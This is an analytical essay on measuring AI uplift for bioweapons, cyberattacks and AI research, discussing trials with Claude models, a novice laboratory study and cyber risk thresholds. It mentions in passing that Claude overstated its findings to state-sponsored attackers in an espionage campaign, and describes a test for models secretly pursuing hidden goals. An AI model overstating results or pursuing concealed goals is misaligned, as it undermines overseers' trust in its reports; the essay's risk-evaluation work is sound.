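| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures.

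Unlike the ratio, an absolute limit can always be reached and doesn't shift with chance variation in the control group's scores. But it doesn't measure uplift. If biologists could write a good protocol with just the internet, the assisted group would meet the limit even if the model had contributed nothing. Interpreting the result still requires a control group.

The average number of failures is also an odd thing to limit, because a single failure is enough to ruin the procedure. The share of protocols with no critical failures matters more. Suppose a writer is equally likely to fail at each of the 18 points, and that the failures are unrelated. An average of 1.8 failures then means that about 15% of protocols have no critical failures. At an average of 4.3, the figure is 0.7%, and at 6.6 it is 0.03%. The average was only a third lower with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, but under these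 assumptions a protocol with no critical failures was about 27 times as likely.

The assumptions are certainly too simple. If most people fail at the same few difficult points, flawless protocols will be rarer than this calculation suggests, and they may suddenly become common when a model gets those points right. An average doesn't show whether failures are concentrated at a few points, so Anthropic would learn more by also reporting how often people failed at each one.

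Comparisons between the models are also shaky. The newer Opus 4.6 appears to have done worse than Opus 4.5, but people in the earlier trial had four days to use their 16 hours, while those in the later one had three. Anthropic warns that such differences in conditions may explain some of the results. The two Opus models differ by one failure, and the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview is only slightly larger, at 1.3 failures.

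The agent's protocols all scored at or above the middle of the range for the biologists who used the same model. This result is more surprising, since the earlier experiments on human-AI teams might suggest that trained biologists would catch some of the model's mistakes and outperform it. Five runs are too few to show that the agent was better, but there is no sign that the biologists added anything. For this kind of written task, testing the model as an agent may be a reasonable and much cheaper substitute for a human trial. Anthropic emphasises, however, that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing it and carrying it out.

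In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to develop a plan for a catastrophic biological attack, again with 16 hours. Anthropic would consider the result notable if even one participant wrote a plan that outside graders judged to be both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No one wrote such a plan. The graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

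For catastrophic misuse, it makes more sense to look for a single success than to take an average, because one capable attacker is enough. But ten people is a very small sample. If 10% of such biologists could write a credible plan with the model, there would still be a 35% chance that none of the ten did. If 5% could, the chance would be 60%. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, so its measure of uplift is the graders' impression of how much the model helped.

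### Teams, and the value of a specialist

The next trial, in June 2026, was small, but it came closer to using the kind of "well-resourced team" in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. To test Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic assembled five teams, each with a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced LLM user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps of their plans, but reviewers who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one.

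Novices get too little out of the models, so it is sensible to put an experienced LLM user on each team. But this makes the result harder to interpret, because the LLM user may contribute skills of their own. Testing the same three people without a model would show how much of the result was due to the model.

Another exercise from the same month produced what Anthropic considers the strongest evidence from any single test that Mythos 5 might reach CB-2. It tested whether a model can replace scarce expertise, using a beneficial task as a proxy for a harmful one. Six biologists, each paired with an LLM expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three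 specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, the result could well be chance. If specialists and generalists were equally good and their ranking were random, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. There was also no comparison without the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been on this task. Generalists with 16 hours and a search engine might have done nearly as well as specialists, in which case the model had little advantage to remove.

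The graders estimated that teams without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce similar work, with an average of 72.5. The teams with AI took 16 hours, or two working days, so the implied speed-up is about 36-fold. This is an expert guess, but even if it is ten times too high, the model would still have made the work about 3.6 times faster. Such a speed-up wouldn't count towards the current CB-2 threshold unless the model also replaced a specialist.

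In September, Anthropic repeated the trial with Claude Mythos 5.1, using the same problem and a similar format, with two specialist and three generalist teams. The results were more mixed. This time the specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

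The two exercises make it fairly plausible that a generalist with a current model can produce a written plan close to a specialist's. They are much weaker evidence that the model can replace the specialist. In September the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that the model had not flagged, and across Anthropic's wider expert testing, users who knew how to challenge the model caught errors that others carried forward. Graders reading a plan may miss the same errors, particularly subtle ones. If they do, the two kinds of team will look more alike on paper than they would in a laboratory.

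## The biology trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, attempting practical biology with almost no instructions. About half, picked at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, along with a shorter summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. On-screen trials had suggested that AI would help novices a lot. In the laboratory, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core work, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

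### How the trial worked

The participants had five tasks, which together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. The last was to measure RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Active Site told participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions.

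The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science. They are therefore a fairly good match for the person with a basic technical background described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold.

The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the usual safety filters. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended.

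The design avoided several problems that can spoil such trials. Everyone took the same four-hour course on using LLMs before the random assignment. Firewalls blocked AI models for the internet group. Four of its 76 members admitted to using them occasionally anyway, but leaving those four out didn't change any of the conclusions. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Twenty-five people quit or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not having finished.

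### Nine completions

Only nine people completed all three core tasks: four of the 77 with AI and five of the 76 without. The uplift ratio U is therefore 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with AI had finished, U would have been 1.18.

With so few completions, chance can easily hide a real effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 4% to 8%, the AI group in a trial of this size would still have no more successes than the other group about 18% of the time. The researchers calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for much higher success rates, but the tasks were harder than they expected.

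The trial is strong evidence against a very large effect on these tasks, but it can hardly distinguish a modest benefit from none. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts before the results were known, and the median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. If AI had brought the success rate to 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. A fivefold uplift is also well outside the confidence interval.

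The virologists among the forecasters were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without AI and 40% with it. But these figures give a U of only 1.3, close to the estimate the researchers later reached by combining the tasks. The virologists mainly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters were much closer on the success rates, at 8% and 16%, but they expected AI to double the chance of success.

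The individual tasks look better for AI:

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, and did so about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant. But that comparison excludes people who gave up, and having AI may have affected who did. It is also one of several comparisons, so its significance could be due to chance.

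After the main analysis, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The estimate of U for a typical task is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Part of the extra precision comes from assuming that AI has similar effects on different tasks. Good results in growing cells therefore raise the estimate for assembling DNA, where the AI group did slightly worse. The assumption is reasonable, but a chatbot could plausibly be good at explaining one task and bad at another.

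The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, so a group with more starters will tend to lead on many steps. A separate analysis of how far each person got gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. My best estimate from these results is an effect somewhat above 1 and probably below 2, though the data are also consistent with a larger one.

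An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a bigger difference, but with just ten people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of five volunteers with OpenAI's o1 model completed a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of five who had only the internet, a U of 3. But even if AI made no difference, chance would put at least three of the four successful volunteers in the AI group about one time in four. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck. The totals after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper describes one further success in the internet group but raises that group's count from one to three.

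### Unskilled hands or bad advice

The trial's low completion rates led to disagreement about what had stopped participants from finishing. One explanation is that they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. If so, better chatbots will remove this barrier slowly, if at all. The other explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case the barrier may already be disappearing as models improve.

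Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues for the first explanation. Instructions for most techniques have been published for decades, but biologists learn to carry them out by failing repeatedly under a mentor. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on feel, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed to be a biological weapon from a rooftop and harmed nobody, because its specialists had no experience with the particular steps. A reader who had worked with DNA objected that the essay exaggerates the skill needed for ordinary materials, and that the cult was exceptionally incompetent. One group's failure is weak evidence about what others could do.

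*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* adds that a weapons programme has to integrate many stages of work and keep a skilled organisation running. The trial did not test either ability, because it tested the tasks separately in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. If integration is as hard as the article suggests, even a high success rate in such a trial would overstate what novices could do by themselves.

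Some evidence from the trial fits the tacit-knowledge explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text can't. Heavier users of the models were not clearly more successful at growing cells. The virologists' forecasts also suggest that experts forget how much they had to learn.

Other results fit it badly. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult without a mentor, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet group managed it. In the warm-up, so few people met the accuracy standard at first that the organisers relaxed the rule for moving on, but by the end 78% of the internet group had met the original standard.

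Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) would predict these results. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take vastly different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to run a whole procedure reliably and years of experience to diagnose an undocumented failure. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, the success rates for the basic tasks are worrying whether or not AI improved them. But the trial did not test this crucial claim about routes.

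### What the laboratory notebooks revealed

The AI group lost its lead at the DNA assembly task. The published percentages imply that about 14 people with AI produced the harmless virus, compared with nine without it. Only four of those 14 also completed the DNA task, compared with five of the nine.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with the models and reconstructed what people had done. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it is the kind of problem where a language model should be most useful.

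Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, according to their notebooks, and another four used a method that could not work. Of the 29 people left with a workable approach, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which implied a success rate of only 21% and made it look as though clumsy laboratory work had stopped most of the others. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right.

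So wrong choices at the computer account for a large part of the failures on this task. The conversations also contain a lot of incorrect advice. The original researchers, too, found that models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The Los Alamos team saw a cruder error when an earlier ChatGPT, which could handle video and audio, told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

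It is less certain that better advice would have given the other participants a 41% success rate. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials. Counting only the last attempt could also mislead. Someone might have started with the right combination, spoiled it through poor technique, and then switched to a wrong one. The reanalysis would then count a failure that began with poor technique as a wrong choice of materials. The hands-on work also remained difficult, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed.

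The reanalysis also gives no matching figures for the internet group. It can explain why people with AI failed, but uplift depends on how much better they would do than people without it. As a rough upper estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% who succeeded with only the internet, which gives a U of about 1.8.

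Better advice about DNA could have made a larger difference to how many people finished all three core tasks. But even if all 14 people with AI who produced the virus had also completed the DNA task, only 18% of the group would have finished all three. U would be about 2.8, assuming nothing else changed. This is not a limit on what AI could achieve, because newer models might also help people produce the virus or save time that they could spend on other tasks.

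### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team found, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. The second improvement could matter as much as the first, because novices often don't know which facts to include in a question. Both findings concern the models' advice, which nobody in this part of the work carried out in a laboratory.

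No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have been published yet. The closest result to a contrary one comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an LLM. This is compatible with the Active Site trial, in which four novices with LLMs succeeded at all the core tasks. To contradict that trial, AISI would need to show that novices with an LLM succeed more often than similar novices without AI. AISI also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, but writing a procedure is an earlier step than completing one.

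Tests of the models themselves point in both directions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks. That supports the view that a repeat of the trial would turn out differently. On the other hand, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. (The test is unrelated to LAB-Bench, despite the name.)

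One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. An expert working with the model could supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not, so the same model may help an expert much more than a novice. Choosing the next experiment in a research project is harder than following an established procedure, so the agents' scores probably understate how much current models could help with tasks like those in the trial.

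After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters probably agreed so closely in large part because they had all just seen the same single result. They also made these forecasts before the reanalysis suggested that wrong advice was a large part of the problem, so 7% now looks too low to me as a central estimate.

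### One point on a curve

The trial's most useful number for thresholds may be the success rate without AI. METR (2026), in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, notes that experts had disagreed widely about what novices could do unaided. The baseline makes future results easier to interpret. The post gives the example of a 15-percentage-point gain, which would mean a success rate of about 22% and a U of 3.3. The baseline is uncertain, since five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%.

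A danger level set at one novice in 20 completing these core tasks would be useless, because the internet group exceeded that rate without AI.

The trial does not settle whether the models crossed a threshold defined by the difference that AI makes. In the earlier example of a tolerable risk, with one attempt every 20 years, a model could add at most two percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. The observed success rate in the trial was 1.4 points lower with AI, but the data are also compatible with a true gain of about seven points. If success in the trial stood for success in an attack, this result would make a fivefold uplift very unlikely, but it would not show that the models were within the two-point limit.

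The trial's results don't directly show whether someone could carry out an attack. The trial was easier in some ways, because an attacker would have to obtain a laboratory and materials and then turn a virus into a weapon. But an attacker could also work for more than eight weeks, study outside the sessions and get help from other people. METR says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effects of AI.

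The participants also represent only one kind of user. In Righetti's risk model, most of the baseline danger comes from trained biologists, who are harder to test. METR notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

To find a crossing point, researchers would need results from the same tasks with several generations of models, and preferably with several kinds of user. So far there is only one such result, for students using models from mid-2025, and it shows no crossing. The Los Alamos pilot cannot serve as an earlier result because its task was different and experts stepped in to help. Repeating the trial with current models would provide a second result.

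## Cyberattacks and AI research, where the AI does much of the work

People had to do all the physical work in the Active Site trial because a chatbot cannot handle a pipette. But breaking into a computer network or developing a new AI model happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI system can do much of the work itself. The more it does, the less the person adds, and the closer the pair's performance comes to that of the system alone. Once the person adds very little, testing the system alone gives nearly the same result as a trial of the pair, for less money.

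### How the two scores converge

Suppose a system succeeds at some task with probability a, and the person supervising it notices and repairs 30% of its failures. The pair then succeeds with probability a + 0.3 × (1 − a):

| System alone | System and person | Difference | Synergy ratio (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 24 points | 2.20 |
| 60% | 72% | 12 points | 1.20 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 points | 1.02 |

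The person is equally skilled in every row but has fewer failures to repair as the system improves. In the last row, the person could easily lower the success rate. If they also spoil 2% of the attempts that would have succeeded, the pair succeeds 94.6% of the time, slightly less often than the system alone.

A small difference in success rate per step can matter in a long operation. If each of ten steps has the success rates in the last row, the system completes all ten 60% of the time and the pair 70%.

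In phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to give away information or click on a harmful link, AI alone may already score about as well as a person working with AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of email on 101 participants. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, emails by human experts and emails by AI alone each got 54%, and AI emails with a person involved got 56%. With roughly 25 people per group, the difference between 54% and 56% is less than one person's click. For someone who could otherwise have sent only the generic email, the uplift ratio (U) is 4.7, and a test of the AI alone would have given 4.5.

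A threshold on the pair is still informative when the person supplies something the system lacks. Testers usually give a system a target, a starting point and a clear goal, whereas an attacker has to provide these. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic, whose Claude model the group used, the human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per intrusion. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes overstated what it had found. If an intrusion would have failed without those interventions, the system would have scored zero if tested alone, even though it did most of the work.

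How well people can judge an AI's results depends on their skill. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's network, with permission. The best agent outscored nine of the ten professionals, but 18% of the weaknesses it reported were not valid. An expert could probably discard most of these false reports, while a novice might waste days on them. The agent's score alone could therefore be close to what a novice would achieve with it but underestimate what an expert would achieve.

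Users of the same system may also have different access to its abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Access can also depend on whether a user has a program's source code, the form in which programmers write it. In July 2026, Anthropic began to let all users of Claude Opus 5 search source code for flaws, while still blocking searches of finished programs. Attackers more often have only the finished program, so the rule favours defenders, though it gives little protection to software whose source code is public.

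Finally, AI can greatly increase the number of successes per person without raising the success rate per attempt. Suppose a hacker makes one attempt a week and succeeds 5% of the time. An AI system with the same success rate has a U of 1 when measured per attempt. But if the hacker can supervise 100 such attempts a week, expected successes rise from one every 20 weeks to five a week. A trial that gives each participant one target would not detect this increase. For cyberattacks, it seems better to measure what a person can achieve within a fixed time and budget.

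### What the cyber thresholds cover

The companies disagree about whether a cyber threshold should apply to the system or to a person using it. Jackson and colleagues compared the published thresholds in January 2026:

| Threshold | Which person | What the system makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of important software flaws |
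| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who only states a goal | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or novel attacks from start to finish |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Not specified | High-impact attacks that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon, Critical | Moderately skilled | Discovering valuable new flaws and automating their use |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
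| Magic, Critical | Malicious expert | At least a tenfold cut in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, among other conditions |

Testers can check OpenAI's thresholds without recruiting anyone, by giving a model an isolated copy of a well-defended network. Amazon's and Microsoft's definitions depend on what a person of a certain skill can do with the model, so testing the model alone can only approximately determine whether it meets them. Magic, a small company that develops coding models, gives a number, which is unusual, but someone still has to estimate what the attack would have cost without AI.

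OpenAI also set a numerical threshold in its 2023 draft framework, under which a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key tasks in a cyber operation. OpenAI later removed this threshold, and Jackson and colleagues say the reason is unknown. A limit on time saved would cover a hacker who supervises 100 attempts at once, but it would be useless for a system that needs no supervision, because the ratio of human hours without the system to human hours with it would be infinite.

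Anthropic's older policy named systems that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks. Its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 applies the current policy's thresholds to chemical and biological weapons and to the autonomy of AI systems, and describes the cyber tests in a separate chapter. In those tests, Opus 5 is better than Claude Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks but substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds. This ranking helps in choosing safeguards, but it does not show how close any of the three models is to a dangerous level.

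Jackson and colleagues mainly object that the thresholds concentrate on novel and fully automated attacks. Ordinary attacks could become much more common before any system reaches those thresholds. The companies can reply that they wrote the thresholds for catastrophes, and that more fraud, however costly, does not belong in the same category as a long power grid failure. That distinction is fair, but many ordinary attacks can add up to a very large loss, and none of the thresholds in the table includes a limit on the total.

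### Few trials with people

Meta ran one of the first controlled tests of hackers with and without AI, published in 2024 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It recruited 62 of its own employees, half of whom had experience in offensive security. Each person attempted one hacking exercise with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experienced nor the inexperienced employees did significantly better with the model.

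The result is now only of historical interest, because the model is old and was not designed to work as an agent. The order of the exercises also limited the findings. All participants used the model second, so practice could have inflated its effect and tiredness could have hidden it. Giving half of them the model first would have separated these influences. Vaccaro and colleagues include Meta's work among the studies of harmful tasks that have problems such as small samples and missing control conditions.

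Trials like Meta's are still rare, even though hacking is much easier to test than biology. Researchers can build an isolated network and have participants carry out a complete attack on it, so they don't need a harmless substitute for the dangerous step. They also find out at once whether an attempt worked. Lin and colleagues' comparison of professionals with agents is newer and more realistic than Meta's trial, but it had no group assigned to work with an agent. It therefore gives two of the three scores that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, but not the score for people and AI working together.

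Developers mostly test the models alone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable levels, and tested 18 models available by July 2025. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Four months later, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign. The attackers may have used a newer model, and the campaign might not count as crossing that yellow line. But the attackers also had resources that a standard test leaves out, including their own software for directing the model and people to correct it.

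### A threshold from a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose replacing yes-or-no cyber thresholds with probabilities calculated with a Bayesian network. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of the emails a model can write, with a few possible states. Arrows connect causes to effects. A node with no causes in the network gets a starting probability for each state, and every other node gets a table of probabilities for each combination of its causes' states. The last node might be the level of risk, with states running from "low" to "intolerable".

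Their worked example is phishing. The chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on nodes for the attacker, such as the quality of the AI's language, and for the defender, such as email filtering. The researchers list the kinds of evidence that could supply the probabilities but don't calculate the risk from any actual model.

An invented network with three nodes shows how such a calculation would work. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a new model can write expert-quality phishing emails, and that 70% of employees have strong filters. The chance that an employee opens an email is as follows:

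| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-quality email | 10% | 50% |
| Ordinary email | 2% | 12% |

Averaging over both uncertainties gives an 11.8% chance that an employee opens an email. The model then passes a test that 90% of expert-quality models and 20% of weaker ones pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is expert-quality rises from 40% to 75%, and the chance that an employee opens an email rises to 17.8%. If the threshold were 15%, this one test result would put the model over it.

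If every employee had a strong filter, the same calculation would give 8%, and the model would be well below the threshold. This is an advantage over a capability threshold, which would give the same result in both cases. Defenders can also use the network to estimate which change in the model or its surroundings would alter the risk most, and so decide where to spend their money.

The weak point is the link between passing a test and having the ability it is meant to measure. If half of the weaker models could pass the test, instead of 20%, passing would raise the probability that a model is expert-quality to only 55%. The chance that the recipient opens the email would then be 14.3%, below the threshold. Nobody knows these pass rates precisely, because measuring them would require an independent way to tell which models are expert-quality. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard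 method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities.

The numbers would come from past incidents, experiments, tests of models and expert judgement. Researchers can treat an expert's estimate as equivalent to a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts a success rate at 30% and the estimate counts as 20 observations. If researchers then observe 80 real cases with 40 successes, the combined estimate is 46%. If they observe only five cases with three successes, it is 36%, because the expert's estimate still counts for 20 of the 25 observations. Data on AI-enabled attacks are often this sparse.

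Even plentiful data can mislead about AI's effect on cyberattacks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, a 311% increase that Jackson and colleagues cite in their case study. Most of the rise probably had causes other than AI, because the group had already counted about 1.6 million attacks in the first quarter of 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Jackson and colleagues also warn that companies selling security products may overstate the threat.

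Unlike multiplying success rates, a network can represent steps that depend on each other, and critics can see exactly which assumption to dispute. But someone has to supply many more probabilities. A node with five causes that each have two states needs 32 rows in its table, and with four states each it needs 1,024. Researchers can reduce the number by merging states, but a node that records only success or failure ignores partial success. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to random simulation partly because, they argue, simulation typically requires established historical data. They seem to overstate the difference, since Murray and colleagues ran their simulations on ranges supplied by experts. Both methods depend heavily on experts for now, and neither determines how much risk is intolerable.

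### More attacks, mostly of familiar kinds

In another case recounted by Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. The criminal almost certainly could not have done this alone. The case also shows high output per person, which standard tests rarely measure.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

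This supports the complaint that cyber thresholds focus too much on novelty. An agency can observe a marked rise in attacks even if most of them don't involve the unknown flaws or novel strategies in the "Critical" definitions. In the risk model, the main change appears to be more attempts, and the chance of success per attempt may be no higher. In a Bayesian network, the report would raise the estimated volume of attacks and leave their estimated quality almost unchanged.

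The report also shows a limit of thresholds that companies apply to their own newest models. Safeguards on the best closed models don't affect attackers who use cheap open ones. A company could follow its policy fully and still have no influence on these attacks. It could do more about resold access by checking its customers.

The rise does not directly measure uplift, because nobody knows how many attacks the same people would have made without AI, and investigators may have become better at recognising AI's involvement. But one would expect a wave of familiar attacks like this if AI mainly saves attackers time. Of the thresholds above, only Magic's includes that kind of uplift, and only as lower costs for experts.

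### Measuring the acceleration of AI research

The companies' thresholds for AI research usually concern how fast the research moves, because the danger is that powerful systems arrive before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or the balance of power.

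Anthropic applied this definition to Claude Opus 5 through two tests. The first is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. The second is whether the model is close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. The first test sets a threshold for the joint performance of AI and the whole company, while the second sets one for the model alone.

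OpenAI's framework sets its Critical level for AI self-improvement much higher. One way to reach it is for a model to cut the time needed for a generational improvement to a fifth of what equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A company working at three times its old speed would be past Anthropic's limit but well short of OpenAI's. Neither number marks a natural boundary. Doubling the pace halves the time society has to prepare for each advance, and how dangerous that is depends on how much preparation is needed.

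The same name can also refer to a different danger. Shanghai AI Lab's test for its "uncontrolled AI R&D" yellow line checks whether a model secretly pursues another goal while appearing to pursue the one it was given. None of the 18 models tested crossed that line, but this result doesn't show how much they sped up research.

How much AI speeds up one part of a project is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the whole. Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding now takes 5% of the project's original time and everything else still takes 50%, so the project takes 55% as long and is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

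By the same arithmetic, once coding is ten times faster, speeding up everything else by only 11% is enough to double the overall pace. Reaching OpenAI's factor of five would require AI to save 80% of the total time, which is impossible while half of the work stays as slow as before.

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. They may instead switch to projects that need a lot of code, because code now takes less effort to produce, and gain more than 1.8-fold. Or they may have to wait for computing power to run their experiments, and gain less. A company therefore has to measure the pace of the research itself.

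### Trials with software developers

The best-known experiment on coding speed found that AI slowed developers down. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on 16 developers who worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. With AI, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tasks took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

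The slowdown is out of date, but the developers' error in judging their own speed is still relevant. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when it actually made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If a company's researchers made the same error today and reported that AI had doubled their speed, the true figure would be about 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether people using current agents still overestimate by that much.

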